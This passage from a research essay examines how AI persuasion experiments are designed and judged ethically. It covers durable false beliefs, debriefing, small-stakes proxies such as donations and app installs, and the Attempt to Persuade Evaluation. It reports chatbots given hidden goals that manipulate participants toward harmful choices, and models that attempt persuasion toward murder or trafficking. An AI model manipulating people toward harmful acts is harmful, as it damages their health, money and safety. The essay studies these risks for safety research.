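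A correction may also wear off faster than the falsehood. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports an experiment that varied whether people saw misinformation, whether they saw a correction, and whether they answered questions immediately or after a delay. It measured each effect by partial eta squared, roughly the share of the otherwise unexplained variation that the effect accounts for. The correction had a slightly larger effect than the misinformation when people answered immediately (0.49 against 0.43), but a smaller one after a delay (0.07 against 0.15). A third rating taken minutes after a corrective chat can't rule out this pattern.

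### Why nobody can compare durability directly

There is a two-month result for debunking but not for bunking, because Costello and colleagues corrected the false beliefs immediately and report no follow-up after the session. A follow-up two months later would have compared debunking with bunking followed by a correction, so it could not have measured the lasting effect of uncorrected bunking.

This leaves a large gap in the evidence on whether bunking and debunking have symmetric effects. Suppose each immediately moves belief by 12 points, but the effect of bunking fades within a week and the effect of debunking lasts for years. The long-term harm from bunking would then be far smaller than the long-term benefit from debunking. The effect of bunking could instead last longer, since people who have started to believe a theory may look for more material that supports it.

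Long-term evidence is also scarce outside AI research. *What do we study when we study misinformation?*, a review of 555 papers from 2016 to 2022, criticizes the field for focusing too much on short-term consequences. *Unringing the bell* notes that uncorrected false memories can last for months or years. False beliefs from a chatbot may therefore not fade by themselves.

### Partial remedies

Researchers could delay the correction by a few hours, ask participants to rate their belief again that evening or the next morning, and then correct it. If the debunking group followed the same schedule, researchers could compare the two directions over the same interval, but they would learn little about the following months. For example, a 12-point effect might fall to 11 points after a day. If it keeps losing a twelfth of its size each day, it will be below 0.1 points after two months. If it stabilizes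 after the first day, it will still be 11.

Participants could also repeat the theory to a friend or act on it during those hours, and some would never come back. If 10% of 500 people missed the second session, 50 would keep an uncorrected false belief. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* describes a version of this problem in online studies, where a participant can close the browser before the debriefing. Greene and colleagues suggest sending the debriefing to everyone who completed the first part and giving people who want to leave early a prominent button that leads to it, though neither step ensures that they read it.

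**Using harmless falsehoods.** Greenspan and Loftus could leave some students uncorrected for a week because being wrong about the color of a stranger's jacket matters little. A chatbot could similarly argue for the right answers to trivia questions with some participants and the wrong answers with others, and researchers could follow both groups for months before correcting anyone. Of these designs, only this one would directly compare how long true beliefs and uncorrected false beliefs last. But conspiracy theories may last because believers keep hearing about them and discussing them with people who agree, and participants would rarely do either with trivia answers.

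Researchers could have an AI argue for a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, which many people have never heard of and might doubt. The AI could raise participants' belief using accurate evidence, and nobody would need to correct them afterward. Researchers could then test whether an increase in belief in a conspiracy lasts as long as a decrease. They would not learn whether an increase based on invented evidence lasts as long, since participants who looked up the claims would find that they were true.

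Following participants after the debriefing is the easiest remedy to justify, because it exposes nobody to more falsehoods. It would show whether belief in the theory returns as the correction's effect fades, and how many participants still believe it more than they did at the start. It can't show how long the belief would have lasted without a correction. But an ethics board has good reason to require it, since the claim that a bunking study does no lasting harm depends on what happens after participants leave.

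Greene and Murphy chose this kind of follow-up even though they acknowledge that a group without a debriefing would have been scientifically useful. They were reluctant to let anyone leave with uncorrected misinformation during the pandemic, so they showed each person half of the fake stories at the start and the other half a week later. The same arrangement could work with chatbots if each participant named two theories and discussed only one at first. However, bunking one theory can raise belief in others, so the second theory would be an imperfect comparison.

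### Warnings in the consent form

The consent statement in the conspiracy experiments warned participants about inaccurate information. This makes the deception fairer, but it may also make people more careful than they would be with a chatbot at home. If so, the experiments understate how persuasive bunking can be.

A warning seems to have more effect when it refers more closely to what follows. Greene and Murphy showed some participants posters with general advice to think carefully about the news they read and share, but the posters had no consistent effect on how well people distinguished true stories from fake ones. They also describe an earlier experiment that warned people that some of the headlines they were about to judge might be misleading. That warning slightly reduced how accurate the headlines seemed. The line in the conspiracy consent form falls somewhere between the two, since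 it referred to the study's content but not to the chatbot's instructions.

A warning that weakened both directions equally would make AI look less persuasive overall without affecting the comparison between them. A warning that mainly protected people against falsehoods would bias the comparison. Suppose unwarned participants would move 16 points after bunking and 12 after debunking, and the warning removes 4 points from bunking alone. The experiment would then measure 12 points in both directions and miss bunking's advantage. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments read the same statement, so their data can't show whether this happened.

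Researchers could measure how much a more explicit warning changes persuasion in each direction by randomly varying the wording. They would warn all participants that some information might be inaccurate, and would also tell half of them that the AI might have instructions to argue for something false.

A more explicit warning would not reduce the need for a debriefing. In two experiments with 2,683 participants, Brashier and colleagues labeled headlines as true or false before, during or after people read them (abstract in MindBlog's *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, 2021). A week later, people who saw the labels after reading were better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw them before.

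## Testing persuasion toward harmful actions

A debriefing can't undo a harmful act the way it can correct a false belief. If a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking their medication, send their savings to a stranger or attack a passer-by, a later explanation won't restore their health or money, or help the passer-by, who never agreed to take part. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) say that researchers cannot defend causing real harm in an experiment on people, so they measure milder outcomes that might indicate such harm.

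Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI could persuade people to put money into a fraudulent fund. They could measure any of four outcomes:

- Stated intention: the participant says they would consider investing.
- Simulated choice: the participant picks the fund for an imaginary investor.
- Small real choice: the participant stakes part of a £1 bonus, which is the most they can lose.
- Harmful act: the participant sends the fund their savings.

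No ethics board could reasonably let researchers persuade people to give up their savings, so researchers have to infer from safer measurements how people would respond to such persuasion.

### Choices in imaginary situations

Sabour, Liu and colleagues ran a simulated-choice experiment with 233 people for *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). Each participant played someone seeking advice about either a purchase, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication, or an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product with signs of an online scam, one that exceeded the buyer's budget and needs, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawal, unrestrained venting and self-blame.

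Participants rated each option on a 10-point scale, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. GPT-4o was instructed to give one group neutral help. With a second group, it had a hidden goal of steering participants toward a particular harmful option. With a third, it had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants switched.

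| Situation and change | Neutral help | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases, to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems, to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% with neutral help and 62.3% with a hidden goal. The hidden goal therefore added either 33 or 26.5 percentage points, a large effect either way. The list of tactics did not detectably increase the rate of harmful switches.

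These results also suggest that the effect of good advice may not predict the effect of bad advice. The neutral chatbot moved people to the best option about equally often in both kinds of situation, but the manipulative one moved them to harmful options much more often for purchases. A test of helpful advice alone would have missed that difference. The comparison is rough because the neutral chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone, and participants may have started with different preferences in the two situations.

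The University of Hong Kong's ethics committee approved the experiment. The researchers excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, and afterward told participants the purpose of the study and the best option in each situation. The exclusions were sensible, but they may have removed some of the people who are easiest to manipulate, which would make the measured effect of the manipulation too low. On the other hand, participants lost nothing by making a bad imaginary purchase, so they may have followed the chatbot's advice more readily than they would with their own money.

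### Intentions and small stakes

Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India to consider a public policy, two investment funds or two nutritional supplements, and tried to make the stakes feel real. About two-thirds of participants talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the rest, they gave it the same goal but instructed it not to deceive or invent misinformation. The remaining participants read information cards that also favored one side.

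Afterward, each participant could state an intention and give up some money. The table shows whether those who talked with the AI did so significantly more often than those who read the cards.

| Subject | Stated intention | More often with AI? | Commitment of money | More often with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Interest in signing a petition | Yes | Donate from a bonus of $3 | No |
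| Finance | Ask to consult a financial adviser | No | Stake a bonus of $1 on their investment plan | Yes |
| Health | Ask to consult a health adviser | No | Give up part of a bonus for a supplement trial | No |

The AI sometimes changed participants' intentions without changing what they did with their money, and sometimes did the reverse. Researchers who measured only intentions because it was safer would have missed the AI's influence on investments. Beliefs did not reliably predict actions either. Participants in India were more likely than the others to make commitments on policy and health, although the conversations strengthened their beliefs less often.

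These actions probably don't all stand for harmful ones. A careful person might ask for a professional adviser after hearing a sales pitch. Participants who staked their bonus expected it to double, stay the same or halve. If the three outcomes were equally likely, a $1 stake would return about $1.17 on average, so accepting the bet could be reasonable. The experiment shows that an AI can influence how people use small sums, but not that it can make them act against their own interests. The missing effects are also hard to interpret because the information cards were persuasive too, especially on health.

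The funds, the supplements and the organizations meant to receive donations were fictional, and no investment took place. The researchers did not let participants leave the browser window, to stop them from looking up the organizations. This design limits what participants can lose, but it adds deception. A Google DeepMind ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. The debriefing included a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz.

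Researchers can also limit the loss by replacing a harmful act with a harmless version of it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment based on scams in which a criminal builds an online romance and then asks the victim to install a fake investment app. Participants chatted for seven days with two partners, one of them secretly a language model. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade them to install a harmless app. Participants who installed it took the same step as a victim, with no way to know the app was safe.

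Even with a harmless app, the study can hurt participants. They may grow attached to someone over a week of conversation and feel humiliated when they learn it was a program. The researchers used authorized deception and fully debriefed everyone, but a board should weigh the week of conversation as well as the final request.

Researchers can also study choices that serve someone else's interests. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared how often participants chose a sponsored book under five conditions. The share ranged from 22.4% to 61.1%, compared with 20% expected by chance. This shows how much the setting can change a choice, but a sponsored book may be just as good as the alternatives, so choosing it isn't necessarily harmful.

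### Inferring harmful influence from donations

The last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides the strongest evidence of influence over what people do with real money. The researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, participants had a text conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or with an AI that discussed an unrelated subject. The researchers instructed Claude to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

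Compared with the unrelated conversation, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence per person (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence (interval 1.5 to 11.6). The fundraisers came from a company that had collected money for this charity for years, and they competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either Claude or the fundraisers.

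An ethics board can easily accept this experiment because the cause is good and nobody can lose more than a pound. The two British bodies that approved the paper's other experiments also approved this one. It is an open question what the experiment implies about requests that a board would never allow.

The inference is most convincing for charity fraud. A fake charity asks for the same act as a real one, with the same arguments, and the donor can't tell them apart. The model may have no information about the fraud either, which would leave it no reason to refuse. So Claude could probably also raise small sums for a plausible fake charity.

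Extending the result to larger sums assumes that people treat their savings like a pound they received minutes earlier. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) offers little support for this assumption. In its first experiment, AI conversations increased donations by 8 pence on average, and by only 12 pence when the bonus was between £2 and £4. These amounts are too small to show what would happen with £2,000.

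For violence or terrorism, the inference needs much stronger assumptions: that the model will make the request, and that people are as open to it as they are to helping children. Most people already approve of charity, so a fundraiser only has to get them to act on that value, whereas a terrorist recruiter has to overcome nearly everyone's moral objections and fear of prison or death. The effect also has to last long enough for the person to carry out the act, and the follow-up on donations provides no evidence that it would.

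However, a terrorist group doesn't need to persuade the average person. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If the same is true of harmful causes, persuasion is most dangerous when it reaches people who already sympathize with violence but have not acted. An ethical experiment can't recruit such people and encourage them to act.

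The petition experiments also show why researchers can't simply use the much larger body of evidence on beliefs to predict effects on actions. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and found almost no correlation between how much each changed support for a petition and how much it increased signing (*r* = 0.05). In the second, they compared eight strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. With so few conditions, both results are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5, so they don't prove that the two effects are unrelated.

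Of the strategies tested, giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing their attitudes, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies increased signing by 23.7 points. An AI that excels at changing beliefs may therefore not be the best at getting people to act.

### Testing whether a model will try

Researchers can avoid exposing anyone to harmful persuasion by testing only whether a model will attempt it. Kowal and colleagues measure this with simulated conversations in a test called the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation. The simulated person starts out rejecting the claim or act, with a belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. One model judges each message, counting any apparent effort to change the person's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions as an attempt, and another identifies refusals. The standard conversation has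 three rounds because models tend to drift off the subject in longer ones.

The evaluation has 100 topics in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and acts that almost everyone considers harmful, such as murder, torture and human trafficking. In 2025, most models tried to persuade on nearly everything except the last category. In that category, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade on around 30% of topics, about half GPT-4o's rate. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, among others, refused almost all of those topics.

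The judge agreed with the three researchers' labels 84% of the time, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 84% doesn't show how often the judge errs over a whole evaluation, because the researchers deliberately included rare and difficult cases. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another, which suggests that some messages have no clear correct label.

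The results depend somewhat on the judge. When five judges rated the same conversations, their estimates of GPT-4o's attempt rate on the harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of GPT-4o as the listener, the range was 57% to 74%. Every judge found attempts on a majority of topics, but a ten-point difference between two models could come from the choice of judge.

Later models differ widely in how often they attempt harmful persuasion. After FAR.AI told the companies about the results, its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reported that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro had greatly reduced their attempts. In the February 2026 tests by Kowal and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made attempts on fewer than 10% of the harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was much higher, ranging from about 25% to about 90% depending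 on a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Rates also rose and fell across successive Gemini Pro releases without a clear trend. Companies therefore can't assume that newer models are safer, and have to repeat the evaluation for every release and setting.

The simulated conversations seem to predict how GPT-4o behaves with real people. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on nearly all the conspiracy theories in the evaluation, and when Costello and colleagues had it argue for such theories to human participants, the same judge found attempts in 97% of conversations. This supports using a simulated listener to measure willingness to persuade, but it does not test the judge.

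### Why willingness does not measure effect

The evaluation's published results do not measure whether the simulated listener changes its mind. Kowal and colleagues defend this choice by saying that an argument that fails with one listener may succeed with another, and that AI can cheaply produce such arguments for huge numbers of people.

The evaluation measures only the attempt rate in the formula, not the effect when the model tries. A rate near zero is still very informative, since a model that won't argue for violence is unlikely to talk anyone into it. But a rate near 100% doesn't show whether the model would convince one person in ten or one in a million.

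The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues suggests that researchers can't fill this gap by counting a model's manipulative tactics. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of Gemini's messages contained such a tactic when its instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. The two versions did not differ significantly in their effects on participants' beliefs or actions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, although this may be because the model used them with people who were already resisting.

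Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier versions, but saw no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues criticize the second finding, pointing out that the average odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled and that Google's experiment had too few data to show whether the increase was real. Their criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish that the model became more effective.

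### Whether simulated listeners respond as people do

If simulated listeners changed their minds as people do, researchers could measure the effect of harmful persuasion without risk to anyone. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared language models' judgments of replies in online discussions with people's own statements about whether those replies had changed their view. Agreement was only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.18).

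The models and the people agreed about the strongest signs of a persuasive reply but differed on others. People responded more to new information and assertive language, while models gave more weight to formatting and to how closely a reply matched the subject. Models also underrated emotional appeals and overrated signs of credibility. A test with simulated listeners could therefore underestimate a scammer who relies on affection or panic and overestimate one who cites credentials.

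People who post their opinions online and invite replies may be unusual, and a model that knows nothing about them has little basis for predicting their reactions. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) describes a fairer test. Participants gave their stance on a topic before and after reading three Reddit comments. The researchers then built a simulated counterpart for each participant, with a matching persona, and showed it the same comments. The models still struggled to reproduce the participants' changes in stance.

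It may help to give the simulated listener an explicit set of beliefs instead of asking a language model to imagine a person's reaction. The simulator in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) splits each message into separate claims, uses probability theory to update the listener's beliefs, and then writes a reply that fits them. But the paper's human experiments had only 171 participants and used debate propositions and subjects that participants chose. Accurate predictions in those experiments would not show that the simulator could predict who would join a violent group.

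Even a model's measured willingness to attempt harmful persuasion can depend on how lifelike the listener is. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. In Kowal and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-4o refused 28% of the harmful topics when another copy of GPT-4o played the listener, but 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

Researchers can't ethically collect data on how real people respond to harmful persuasion, so they can't check whether a simulated listener responds the same way. They could instead check whether a simulator predicts small, safe actions, such as how much of a £1 bonus people donate or whether they install a harmless app. A simulator that failed these tests shouldn't be trusted to predict violence, but passing wouldn't be enough to justify that trust, because the people tested would have little to lose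 and wouldn't be asked to hurt anyone.
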